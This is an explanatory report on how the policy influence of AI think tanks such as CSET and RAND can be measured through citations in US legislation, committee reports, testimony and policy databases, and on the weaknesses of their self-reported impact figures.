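# Measuring the influence of AI policy think tanks by citations in legislation and testimony

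## What gets counted, and what influence would mean

Think tanks research public policy and try to bring their findings to policymakers. Two of the best known in American AI policy are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019, and the RAND Corporation, which is much older and larger and began with research for the US military. Both publish reports, brief officials and send staff to testify before Congress. They point to this activity, and to the government documents that cite their work, as evidence that they make a difference.

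A think tank usually can't point to sales as a company can, because it gives its reports away, and the people who pay for them are often not the people who read them. Clark and Roodman (2013), writing for the Center for Global Development, an international development think tank, noted that think tanks cost their supporters billions of dollars a year, which raises the question of whether they are effective. Clark and Roodman considered this hard to answer because influence on how policymakers think is inherently difficult to measure.

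Bressan and Hoxtell (2023) interviewed think tank staff in many countries for *Whose Bright Idea Was That?* and described growing demands from funders for data on impact. None of the interviewees claimed to have a measurement system that they found useful in every respect, and most doubted at least some of the figures their own organisations tracked. The Aspen Institute, a Washington think tank, has admitted that it sometimes ignores the problem "until a pesky donor asks for evidence". Claiming influence also helps think tanks attract money and staff, as On Think Tanks pointed out in *Not influential but useful* (2024). Citations suit both funders and think tanks because anyone can look them up and count them.

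### Where a report can appear on the way to a law

In this report, a policy document is one written by or for policymakers, and a policy citation is a reference in such a document to a study or report. Citations can enter at several points between a bill's first draft and the final law. The AI Training Act, a short US law of 2022, is a convenient example because its public record is small enough to read in full.

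Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced the AI Training Act in July 2021. It required the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, to provide AI training for federal employees who buy and manage technology. Staff drafting a bill may ask outside experts for advice, but those conversations leave no citation. Some bills open with a findings section, where sponsors set out the facts that justify the bill and can name their sources, but the AI Training Act doesn't have one.

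Think tanks can also be cited in a committee report, in which a committee explains a bill to the rest of the chamber. *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2021), which the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published in October, has seven footnotes in its section on why the law was needed. Two cite the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary expert body created by Congress. The commission had warned that agencies relying only on contractors for digital expertise would stop understanding the technology well enough to buy it sensibly. Another cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Only one cites a think tank, the Brookings Institution, to support the general point that misused AI can invade people's privacy.

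The president signed the bill in October 2022. The enacted *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022) mentions no report, commission or think tank. It refers only to other statutes, mostly for definitions. A note on legislative history, printed after the text, gives the number of the committee report, through which a reader can eventually find the Brookings footnote.

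"Cited in legislation" usually refers to a reference like that footnote, in a document that accompanied a bill. The committee had approved the bill without amendment in August, so its October footnotes justify wording that already existed. The Brookings paper dates from February 2020, and Senate staff may well have read it while drafting the bill, but the footnote doesn't show whether they did.

Think tanks also appear in hearings. Testimony is a witness's written or spoken evidence to a legislative committee, and the Senate's printed record of *Advanced Technology* (2023), a hearing on threats to national security, contains both forms for each witness. The committee's page on *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists three witnesses, all from think tanks: Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director.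 In *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, Murdick (2023) told the senators that many of his ideas drew on CSET's analysis. This is a self-citation, an organisation's citation of its own work, and a search of hearing records for "CSET" will return it along with other references.

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues later referred to this hearing in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill they introduced that December to create an office that would review the most advanced AI models. Romney had been the senior Republican at the hearing, and Maggie Hassan, who chaired it, co-sponsored the bill. The sponsors wrote in the bill's findings that the hearing had "heard testimony" about extreme risks from advanced AI and about gaps in the government's authority to respond. They named neither the witnesses nor their employers, so a search of the findings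 for CSET or RAND would return nothing, even though the link from think tank to bill is unusually easy to see here.

Two other kinds of document are not tied to any one bill. The Congressional Research Service writes background papers for members of Congress, and many of these papers cite outside research. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, for example, covers definitions of AI and options for legislation. The White House and federal agencies also publish reports with footnotes, sometimes years before Congress takes up the subject. The analysts and officials who choose these citations may have no part in the decision that follows.

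Some statutes do name a source. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. AGORA, a collection of AI laws kept by a CSET project, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the findings, legislators endorse the principles of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, and refer to its report. The findings do not mention the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, although its president at the time, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was one of the group's leaders, according to a press release from Senator Wiener's office.

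Legislators often name no sources in their bills. The findings section of the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a federal bill that AGORA lists as *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), cites none. When the findings of these bills do credit someone by name, they credit a public body: a department, a commission or a governor's working group. The sample is small, but there is little reason to expect more citations in the AI laws Congress passes. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) examined 147 AI-related laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from the annual defence authorisation acts, and a short provision inside a very long bill leaves little room for sources.

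### Output, access, uptake and influence

Impact reports often fail to distinguish between output, access, uptake and counterfactual influence. Output is what an organisation produces, such as reports and briefings. Access is the chance to speak to policymakers, for example through an invitation to testify. Uptake is policymakers' visible use of a report, including policy citations, whether or not it changed anything. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what a government decided and what it would have decided without the report. CSET's brochure on its first three years presents all four within a few pages: its reports, its invitations to hearings, its citations by the White House and a Senate committee, and the claim that its work "contributes to legislation".

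An organisation controls its own output, so output is the easiest of these to increase and the weakest evidence of an effect. GSDRC, in its research review *The effectiveness of measuring influence*, reported that a preference for numbers tends to lead organisations to count activities and outputs. Todd Moss, in *What is Think Tank impact?*, classed meetings and publications as outputs and added that a mention in the *New York Times* is not impact either. He wrote that most funders care about press coverage only if it leads to some change in the world.

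Access is harder to classify. Transparify's *Think Tanks by the Numbers* grouped testimony with publications as a policy output, distinct from policymakers' decisions. That seems right for the text of the testimony, which the witness writes. The invitation comes from someone else and does carry some information about standing. But it may also reflect agreement, since On Think Tanks observed that Democrats in Congress invite liberal think tanks and Republicans invite conservative ones. Some invitations also come from bodies that don't vote on bills. In April 2026, Andrew Lohn testified for CSET (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026) before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot pass legislation.

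Uptake is the first of the four that shows a policymaker, or at least a member of staff, doing something with the work, but it shows little beyond that. The Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative, a research group at Penn State, publishes a *University Policy Impact Census* that uses the Overton database to count citations of university research in government documents. The group states that its figures measure "use, not intent or influence". A citation counts the same whether the official relied on the research or criticised it, and the group warns against reading an absence of citations as an absence of impact. The census also leaves out testimony and documents by think tanks, both of which CSET's brochure includes.

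### Three ways of using research

The word "use" is also ambiguous. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the sociologist Carol Weiss argued that people who discussed the use of social science in policy had quite different processes in mind, and she distinguished seven meanings. Later researchers commonly work with three broader categories.

Instrumental use means basing a decision on the research, as when an official reads that agencies lack trained buyers and therefore writes a training requirement. Conceptual use means that the research changes how people understand a problem, perhaps without pointing to any particular decision. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a position already held, or pointing to a study in progress as a reason not to act yet.

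Most impact stories assume instrumental use. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticised the underlying assumption that a single decision-maker starts with a question, searches for evidence, weighs it and applies it. Weiss had concluded in a 1977 article that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. Conaway, in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, a short appreciation of that article, judged this conceptual use likely to be far more common than instrumental use. The Hewlett Foundation, which is among CSET's funders, also accepts that a paper rarely leads directly to a policy change.

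Citation counts can easily miss conceptual use because it is the least likely to produce a footnote. A senator who has come to think of computer chips as a security issue after several years of briefings and articles has no particular report to cite. Symbolic use readily produces footnotes because its purpose is to have something to cite.

A single citation can also fit more than one category. Staff of a California State Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", which describes instrumental use. But Senator Scott Wiener had already referred to the working group's findings in the first version of the bill, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in January 2025, five months before the group published its final report. Governor Newsom had set up the group after vetoing Wiener's previous AI safety bill, so Wiener had good reason to cite the governor's experts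 whatever they recommended. Both readings are plausible, and the statute's wording fits either.

### Influence as a difference between two chances

The counterfactual definition can be written as a subtraction:

influence = P(decision given the report) − P(decision without the report)

P stands for probability, and the decision is a specific one, such as Congress enacting a particular provision. The second term refers to the same situation without the report, with the same senators, lobbying and news. It does not refer to other bills that had no report written about them, because those may differ in many other ways. The result can be negative if a report provokes opposition that defeats the provision it recommends.

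A hypothetical example shows how far influence can diverge from a citation count. Government documents cite Report A ten times, but the provision it supports already has wide backing. No document mentions Report B, but its author presents it privately to a few legislators who had not considered the idea.

| Invented report | Policy citations | Chance without the report | Chance with the report | Influence |
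|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A has ten citations and B has none, yet B has ten times the influence. Seeing whether their provisions pass would probably not correct the mistake, because A's will most likely pass and B's has a 70% chance of failing. B's situation is plausible. When the Center for Global Development presented its own ranking of think tanks by public profile, it cautioned that some succeed by avoiding publicity and concentrating on small, powerful audiences such as legislators.

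The subtraction leaves out how much each provision matters. If A's provision would do ten times as much good as B's, the two reports still count as equally influential. The subtraction also gives odd results when several organisations recommend the same thing. This is one form of what Bressan and Hoxtell call the attribution problem, the difficulty of isolating one actor's effect among many. Suppose two think tanks publish the same proposal in the same week, and either report alone would have persuaded the committee. The committee would still have acted without one of them, so each report has an influence of zero, even though the committee would have done nothing if neither had been published.

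## What CSET and RAND report about their own impact

CSET doesn't try to estimate counterfactual influence in its annual reports. What it counts instead has changed from one report to the next, so the reports are a poor guide to whether its influence is growing.

### CSET's changing totals

*CSET at Three*, CSET's brochure on its first three years, names seven bodies that cited its research. Four are government bodies: the White House, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service. The other three are the American Association for the Advancement of Science and two think tanks, Brookings and the Center for a New American Security. CSET also reports a dozen invitations for its experts to testify before Congress and more than 470 media mentions of its work.

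CSET (2023) gave a full page of its next report to totals for the year. It listed more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers", along with more than 300 briefings, more than 300 media interviews or quotes, and 8 testimonies. The three smaller figures add up to the larger one, so about half of the engagements seem to have been media interviews or quotes.

CSET also lists dated highlights of 2023, so a reader can recount the testimonies. Five were before congressional committees or subcommittees. Two more came from CSET researchers who testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on the same day. The eighth was a session at the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, a private body that advises the government. To reach eight, CSET apparently counted each witness at the commission separately but counted the Academies session once, although several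 CSET researchers and former staff spoke there.

Other definitions give other totals for the same year:

| What counts as testimony | CSET's total for 2023 |
|---|---|
| Appearances before congressional committees about AI | 3 |
| All appearances before congressional committees | 5 |
| These plus the two witnesses at the U.S.-China commission | 7 |
| These plus the National Academies session | 8 |
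| These plus three CSET participants in a Senate forum on AI | 11 |

The two congressional hearings missing from the first row were about North Korea's illicit IT work and Chinese theft of intellectual property. CSET evidently left the Senate forum out of its total, although one of its specialists briefed senators there on Chinese AI research.

Any of these definitions is defensible, but mixing them gives misleading trends. Comparing the brochure's dozen invitations over three years with the eight testimonies in 2023 would suggest that CSET had doubled its rate, but the brochure counted only congressional hearings, about four a year, and 2023 had five of those. Comparisons between organisations are even harder. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported 42 for 2025, but that total combined congressional testimony, state testimony and written comments, so it can't be compared with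 CSET's eight to judge which has better access to Congress.

The totals then largely disappeared. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) refers to "hundreds of briefings" and more than 80 pieces of analysis, but gives no number for testimonies. Its highlights include two appearances before the Senate Judiciary Committee or its subcommittees and two witnesses at the U.S.-China commission. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has no page of totals, and its highlights include two testimonies, both to Congress. Each report's highlights therefore include two congressional appearances, down from five for 2023. The highlights may be incomplete, and 2023 was probably an unusual year because Congress was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. CSET doesn't explain why it dropped the totals, but choosing new measures each year allows an organisation to leave out any that have fallen. CSET relies more on adjectives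 in the 2024 report, and calls its own research, analyses or recommendations "influential" at least six times.

### What CSET claims, and what would confirm it

These reports consist mostly of claims about particular documents and decisions. The claims vary widely in strength, and CSET often presents strong and weak ones together.

Citations are the easiest claims to confirm. CSET's brochure says that a June 2021 White House report on semiconductor supply chains cited its workforce research extensively, and it links to the report so that anyone can check the footnotes. But some of the examples CSET gives come from projects that it or its staff had helped with. According to CSET, a White House strategy on the cyber workforce highlighted work by CSET analyst Ali Crawford, who had also served as an expert reviewer of that strategy. CSET also presents Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection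 of AI statistics, as evidence of the impact of its data tools, but CSET had been a data partner for the 2023 edition. These examples are weaker evidence of demand than a citation from an office with no connection to CSET, though they are not quite self-citations.

CSET says that Congress asked for its advice on provisions of three laws: the intelligence authorisation act for 2021 and the defence authorisation acts for 2021 and 2022. Such requests are closer to a decision than most citations are, because the people asking were working on a specific text. But CSET doesn't say what it advised or whether Congress followed the advice, and its experts may have recommended against something that passed. Congress also passes a defence authorisation act every year, so the two defence acts would probably have become law without CSET's advice. To confirm an effect, a reader would need the request,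 CSET's reply, and drafts of the provision from before and after. These documents rarely become public, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress.

CSET writes that research by Luke Koslosky, one of its analysts, "informed" recently introduced legislation on AI literacy training, but it doesn't name the bill. "Informed" is a vague word that could mean a staff member copied a recommendation into the bill, or only that someone read the paper. A statement from the sponsor, or a findings section in the bill that named the research, would help settle which.

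CSET's claims about biotechnology show how easily citations can be presented as broader influence. In its 2024 report, CSET says its analysis "directly influenced national security decision-making". As support, it offers praise for the work and several citations by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advised Congress and made no decisions of its own. A year later, CSET wrote that its findings had directly informed the commission's final recommendations and executive branch policy. Readers could test the claim about the recommendations by comparing CSET's briefings with the commission's final report, but they can't test the claim about executive branch policy because CSET doesn't say which policy it means.

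Another of CSET's claims rests on the similarity between a study's recommendations and a later policy. In February 2023 CSET published a study by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong that identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies. President Biden later issued an executive order on such investment, which CSET says "ultimately reflected some of the same policies" as the study recommended. CSET is claiming only agreement here, which readers can check by comparing the two texts. But CSET also says that the study appeared at the height of the debate over restricting this investment, so officials were already considering the options and might have chosen the same ones without it. Showing that the study made a difference would require drafts of the order from before and after the study's publication, or an account from someone who helped write the order.

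The weakest claim doesn't allege any influence. In 2021 a bipartisan group of legislators proposed a government centre to translate foreign documents, much as CSET does, and CSET called the proposal "a vindication of our model". The bill's text could confirm that its sponsors reasoned as CSET did, but they could have reached the same idea independently. A hurried reader of an impact brochure may well still count the bill among CSET's results.

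CSET's strongest claim about its impact is that its chip research was "incorporated" into the CHIPS for America Act. Checking this would require matching specific recommendations to provisions in the act and finding out who proposed them first.

Some of the more informative evidence in the brochure is a former official's recollection rather than a citation. In 2019 CSET examined an estimate, then circulating in Washington, that China spent $70 billion a year on AI research, and found it was probably about ten times too high. CSET quotes Mark Lewis, a former senior Pentagon research official, who recalled that people in the department's meetings often cited its work on Chinese AI to say that "according to CSET China is not 10 feet tall". This looks like conceptual use, and it is unusually specific because Lewis remembers CSET's work correcting exaggerations like the mistaken spending estimate.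 A search for policy citations would miss those meetings. However, CSET chose which officials to quote, and nobody knows how many others would have said that they never read its reports.

People can also carry ideas into government. CSET aimed from the start to prepare its staff for careers in policymaking, and counted 19 former staff and students who had moved into public service in its first three years. Saif Khan, who wrote several of its chip reports, went to work at the National Security Council while still a CSET employee. His research could have influenced decisions there without being cited. The 19 moves are easier to verify than what those people changed in government.

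### How RAND presents its impact

RAND covers far more subjects than CSET, and its annual reports give prominence to stories about results. RAND (2025) summarised its report for 2024 with three, saying that it had saved the US government billions in COVID-relief overcharges, identified an inexpensive way to prevent potentially hundreds of thousands of childhood deaths from diarrhoea, and provided a security framework to protect influential AI systems. Only the first is a result already achieved. The second depends on whether health authorities adopt the method. The security framework is an output, and its effect depends on whether AI companies use it. RAND's web page *Services & Impact* also lists "anticipating the future of AI" among the ways in which its research is changing the world, but a correct forecast is useful only if someone acts differently because of it.

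RAND's public list of testimonies is more concrete. RAND's *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), itself a Senate testimony, says the series covers testimony to federal, state and local legislative committees, government-appointed commissions, and private review bodies. The feed that RAND (2026) published in April 2026 has 20 entries going back to June 2024, and 16 of them date from 2025. Only four of those 16 record an appearance before a congressional committee. Three are testimonies to commissions, and two are addenda to earlier testimony, so adding up the entries would count two appearances twice. The remaining seven are written submissions: one to a US Senate committee, two to the New York State Assembly, three to committees of the UK Parliament and one to the European Commission.

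Only one of the 20 entries is testimony to Congress about AI. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND spoke to a Senate subcommittee about the national security problems that artificial general intelligence could create. The Senate Armed Services Committee's official record, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), confirms that he appeared and that the other two witnesses came from the AI companies Scale AI and Cohere. Two of RAND's written submissions also touch on AI. One responds to a proposed EU law on cloud computing and AI, and the other, to British MPs, covers how extremists use the internet, including deepfakes.

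The list is short for an organisation that presents AI as one of its main areas of impact, though it leaves out private briefings. It is more useful than a bare total because each entry gives the witness, the date and usually the committee, which lets readers apply their own definition.

According to RAND's *Congressional Resources*, its congressional relations staff set up meetings between RAND's experts and federal officials, and nearly 400 researchers are available to comment. A count of briefings therefore depends partly on how hard such staff work to arrange them. RAND describes congressional testimony and media work as outreach, which seems accurate.

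### RAND's advice on measurement

RAND has also advised others on how to measure impact. *Assessing Impact to Inform Decisions* (Savitz, Matthews and Weilant, 2017) is a toolkit for the Pentagon's policy office. It recommends starting with a logic model, a diagram that links a programme's inputs, such as money and staff, to its activities, outputs, outcomes and finally strategic goals. Users place each existing measure on the diagram and rate it high, medium or low on validity (how accurately it measures the thing it stands for), reliability (how consistently people can measure it), feasibility (how easily they can measure it) and timeliness (how soon the result is available).

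Savitz and colleagues give one example of a university that counts citations of its researchers' work each year to measure how much knowledge it creates. They rate this measure high on reliability and feasibility, because a database search gives consistent results with little effort. They give it only medium validity, because citations are related to the creation of knowledge but don't measure it directly.

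Citation counts would probably score worse for a think tank than for a university. Researchers who cite a paper are often building on it, so their citations are fairly close to what the university wants to measure. Policy citations are a less direct measure for a think tank that wants to track changes in policy. On the toolkit's scale, a count of them might rate medium for uptake but would probably rate low for counterfactual influence. Savitz and colleagues advise against using a measure with a low rating unless it is the least bad one available, though defenders of citation counts could reasonably reply that they often are.

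Like GSDRC, the toolkit describes a tendency to count activities, and it urges users to measure results as well. RAND partly follows this advice in its annual report, whereas CSET's 2023 totals consist almost entirely of activities and outputs. RAND Europe says it measures the impact of research by the social, cultural or economic changes that follow. Neither a citation nor an invitation to testify would count as impact under that stricter definition.

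Savitz and colleagues also suggest dividing a raw count by a suitable denominator, but impact reports seldom include such ratios. CSET published more than 50 reports in 2023 and featured four publications in its annual report, but it connects only one of the four, the investment study, to a specific government decision. A donor would learn more from the share of all CSET's reports that a government body cited within, say, two years than from a list of the best cases.

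### Who chooses the cases, and who reads them

A list of successes is little evidence of influence without a list of failures. If an organisation makes 100 recommendations and governments would have adopted ten of them anyway, it could truthfully report ten adopted recommendations despite having had no influence. CSET's annual reports don't list recommendations that Congress rejected or studies that nobody used. The 2024 and 2025 reports also include appeals for donations, and few organisations would list their failures in such a document.

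CSET's main funder has been Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $55 million in seed funding and made a second large grant in 2021. CSET's 2023 report lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor to have given more than $100 million and lists no other donor above $6 million. In that year's letter, the director promised to diversify CSET's funding. The donor list in the 2025 report covers only gifts made that year and doesn't include Open Philanthropy. The largest donors on that list are Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, which each gave at least $1 million.

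CSET published its fullest totals while it depended most on a single funder, and stopped publishing them afterwards. Funders' demand for data, which Bressan and Hoxtell documented, therefore can't fully explain what goes into these reports. If it did, one might expect CSET to have published more figures as it gained smaller donors, who probably depend more on what it publishes than a funder that has given over $100 million and can ask for evidence privately.

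RAND is different because much of its money comes from clients who commission research. It lists US government agencies first among its sponsors and runs four federally funded research centres. An agency that pays for a study usually has a question it wants answered, so it is more likely to make instrumental use of the study than of an unsolicited report. But the officials who commissioned the study also have a reason to call it useful, since they have to justify its cost.

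## Citation databases and studies of who gets cited

CSET and RAND choose which citations to publicise, whereas a citation database applies the same search to every organisation. Its users can therefore also count the reports that nobody cited. But the totals depend on which documents the database company has collected and which references its software can recognise.

### How Overton finds citations

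Overton, launched in 2019 by a London company of the same name, is the largest index of policy documents. Szomszor and Adie (2022) describe how the company, where Adie works, builds it. Software visits the websites of selected governments, intergovernmental organisations, think tanks and charities, and downloads their public documents. It then records each document's title, authors and date, and the company classifies the source as a government, a think tank, an intergovernmental organisation or "other".

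Next, the software searches the full text for strings that look like references and picks out details such as the title, source and year. Finally, it tries to match each string to a known work. It searches Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, for academic papers and Overton's own collection for policy documents.

This last step affects think tanks most. If a Senate report cites a CSET paper that Overton hasn't collected, the software can't match the reference and records no citation. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even for works in its collection, Overton prioritizes avoiding false matches over finding every reference. If a senator mentions "a RAND study" in a speech without giving its title, the software would probably have too little information to match it.

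Counts can also rise simply because Overton's collection grows. Szomszor and Adie worked with about 4.5 million documents, and Murat and colleagues with 17.5 million in June 2025. Murat and colleagues found references to other policy documents more often in recent documents than in old ones, possibly because Overton now has more documents to match them to. So a think tank whose total doubles over a few years can't assume that policymakers cite it twice as often.

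The number of sources is uncertain. Szomszor and Adie reported more than 30,000 organisations, while Murat and colleagues counted 2,534 sources in a much larger collection. The figures are consistent only if the researchers counted different things, perhaps individual agencies in one case and websites in the other.

### Many zeros and a few large numbers

Murat and colleagues found that Overton detected references to other policy documents in only 10.6% of the 17.5 million documents. The top 1% of documents each had at least nine such references, and one had 1,352. Since Overton detects none in most policy documents, a missing citation is weak evidence that officials ignored a report.

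With numbers this uneven, an ordinary average can mislead, because a few documents with very long reference lists pull it up. Murat and colleagues instead used a version of the geometric mean:

average = exp(mean of ln(R + 1)) − 1

R is the number of references in a document, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula adds one because zero has no logarithm, then subtracts one at the end to undo the addition.

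Suppose five documents contain 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9 references. The ordinary average is 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8, although four of the five documents have no references. The geometric version starts by averaging ln(count + 1), which is zero for the first four documents and ln(10), or about 2.30, for the fifth. The mean is about 0.46, and exp(0.46) − 1 is about 0.58. If the fifth document had 99 references instead of 9, the ordinary average would rise to 19.8, but the geometric version would rise only to about 1.5.

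Across all the documents in Overton, the geometric mean is 0.14 policy references per document, and the ordinary average is 0.45. A think tank could use the geometric mean for citations of its own reports, so that one heavily cited report wouldn't make the rest look successful. However, this method gives every citation equal weight, whether it comes from a government or another think tank.

### Think tanks citing think tanks

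Overton counts documents written for policymakers as well as by them. Of its 2,534 sources, 1,244 are think tanks and 1,136 are governments. Governments published 85.7% of the documents and think tanks 6.0%, but Murat and colleagues detected a reference to another policy document in 38.0% of think tank documents and only 7.4% of government ones. These shares imply that think tanks produced more than a fifth of all the documents that cite another policy document.

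Overton counts one think tank citing another as a policy citation, even if no official ever reads either report. Such a citation is some evidence of the cited report's standing among specialists, but it doesn't show that policymakers used the report.

The census by Penn State's Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative avoids this problem by leaving out think tank documents as well as testimony. It also requires the cited work to be peer-reviewed research, which would exclude most think tank reports. A think tank could drop the peer-review requirement and still leave out think tank documents, since Overton lets users restrict a search to government sources. Of the seven bodies that CSET's first brochure named as citing its research, only the four government bodies would remain.

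### Who gets cited and who gets invited

Members of Congress tend to cite one kind of think tank in speeches and invite another kind to testify. *Using Ideas As My Maps* (Lerner 2017), a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, compares speech citations with invitations to testify for 133 American think tanks, using data that end in 2005. Lerner measured each think tank's ideology by its board members' political donations. The political scientist Adam Bonica had already placed donors on a scale from liberal to conservative according to which candidates they gave to. Lerner averaged the scores of each board and treated the average's distance from zero as a measure of how extreme the think tank was.

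More extreme think tanks received more citations in floor speeches but fewer invitations to testify. On Bonica's scale, the typical member of either party sits about 1 point from the centre. Lerner estimated that, for an otherwise typical think tank, being 0.2 points further from the centre was associated with about 20 more citations and about 10 fewer testimonies. Lerner's explanation is that politicians risk very little by quoting a like-minded organisation in a speech, whereas a witness has to look like an expert.

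Connections mattered more for testimony than ideology did. Lerner counted employees who had worked in the federal government or as registered lobbyists. Ten more such employees were associated with 20 to 30 more citations, but with 70 to 200 more testimonies, even after Lerner controlled for the think tank's budget and age. An invitation to testify may therefore reflect whom a think tank has hired as well as what it has published. Causation could also run the other way, since an organisation that testifies often is an attractive employer for former officials.

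The exact sizes should be read with some caution. Lerner could identify only about 65% of the board members, and the estimated effect of ideology on testimony shrank by more than two-thirds once the model included budget, age and lobbying. The direction stayed the same in every version. Lerner called both counts imperfect measures of influence and described them as a way to see which think tanks are prominent among people who write policy.

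Press coverage, a third kind of visibility, may also conflict with standing in Congress. Drawing on 135 interviews and a survey of congressional staff and journalists, Rich (2004) argued in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* that many newer think tanks had damaged experts' credibility among public officials through their known ideologies and aggressive pursuit of publicity. On this account, a think tank could gain media mentions while losing the trust that gets its staff invited to hearings. A single total like CSET's "engagements with decision-makers", which apparently adds media interviews to briefings and testimonies, would hide such a change. The conflict may be milder for CSET and RAND, because Rich was mainly concerned with openly ideological organisations.

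The number of invitations also depends on how much expertise Congress has of its own. *Information Wars* (Fagan 2020) studied think tanks closely aligned with a political party. Fagan's LegBranch article on the same research, *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks*, compared witnesses from six of them with witnesses from Congress's own research agencies. Three were conservative (the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute and the Cato Institute) and three progressive (the Center for American Progress, New America and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities). The agencies were the Congressional Budget Office, the Congressional Research Service and the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995.

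Fagan found that the two groups' appearances per hearing moved in opposite directions. When Congress cut its agencies' budgets in the mid-1990s, the number of witnesses from the six think tanks rose sharply. It fell somewhat, then began rising again in the mid-2000s as Congress made further cuts. Committees also called these witnesses more often on issues that divided the parties more sharply.

Fagan argues that party-aligned think tanks make Congress more polarised. The correlation alone can't establish that, since a polarised Congress would also want more partisan witnesses. A think tank can also testify more often because Congress has fewer analysts of its own, even if it is no more persuasive than before. CSET's share of all witnesses at AI hearings would be a better guide to its standing than the number of times it testified.

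### Citations along party lines

Committees' written documents show a similar partisan pattern. In a Northwestern University working paper, *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) assembled about 2 million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021, including some 49,000 from House and Senate committees. They recorded whether each committee document cited a left-leaning, right-leaning or non-ideological think tank, and tested whether this depended on which party controlled the chamber. Committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control, especially in the House.

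An election can change a think tank's citation count even if the quality of its work stays the same. Think tanks also favour their allies when they cite one another. Kim and colleagues found that think tanks with a clear ideology cited their own political camp about five times as often as the opposing one. This is another reason to count government citations separately from citations by other think tanks.

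In the working paper, Kim and colleagues also examined 81,163 policy documents that American government bodies had cited, and separated those that cited scientific research from those that didn't. When government bodies cited a document without scientific references, it usually came from another part of government, whereas a document with such references came most often from a think tank. This suggests that think tanks are an important route by which research reaches officials, although a document needed only one scientific citation to qualify, and officials may have cited it for something other than the research.

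In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) measured how often the two parties' sources cite the same scientific papers. They used congressional committee reports and hearings from 1995 to the start of 2021, together with publications from 121 ideological think tanks. Both sides cited 6.70% of the papers that had at least two citations.

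To judge whether the share of papers cited by both sides was low, Furnas and Wang randomly shuffled the party labels while keeping the number of citations to each paper the same. If party made no difference, 14.08% of the papers would have been cited by both sides, about twice the actual share. The gap was wider in computer science, the field closest to AI, where shared citations occurred at only 20–25% of the expected rate.

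The real overlap may be even lower. Furnas and Wang labelled each committee document by the party that controlled the chamber, but the minority party also invites witnesses to hearings. A paper that only Democrats' witnesses cited could therefore appear to have support from both parties if one of the hearings took place under a Republican majority.

Shared citations may help a think tank show that its appeal is broad. Furnas and Wang found that think tank documents citing papers used by both sides received 36.9% more policy citations than those citing only one side's papers, after they adjusted for differences such as topic and year. They described this as a correlation. Citing such papers may make a report more credible, or better researchers may be more likely both to choose them and to write reports that others cite.

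None of these studies can separate instrumental from symbolic use, because the database entry is the same for both. Coverage in the studies of committee documents ends by 2021, before ChatGPT and the surge of congressional interest in AI that followed, so they may not describe how Congress now uses CSET's or RAND's AI work.

### Citing one's own work

More recent evidence on AI policy comes from comments to federal agencies. When an agency proposes a rule or asks for information, it opens a public file called a docket, where anyone can comment. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 AI-related dockets and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments and mass mailings. They used a language model to extract the citations, then checked whether each cited website or author belonged to the organisation that submitted the comment.

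Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own work at least once, but the top 5% (38 commenters) made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 54.8%. Those 38 averaged about 55 self-citations each, compared with roughly four each for the other organisations that cited themselves. These numbers are approximate because, in tests, the model missed between a tenth and a fifth of the citations that human readers had marked.

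Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of organisation in how much they cited themselves. They had expected businesses to do so more than other groups, as an earlier study of comments on public health had found. The 38 organisations that cited themselves most were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

A count of policy citations should leave out self-citations. A citation is evidence of uptake only if someone else chose to use the work, and an organisation can cite itself as often as it likes. Including self-citations would also distort rankings, because a few organisations would gain far more than the rest. Tran and colleagues estimated that most organisations' self-citation rates ranged from about a sixth of the typical rate for their type to nearly six times that rate, so taking the same percentage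 off every total wouldn't correct the distortion.

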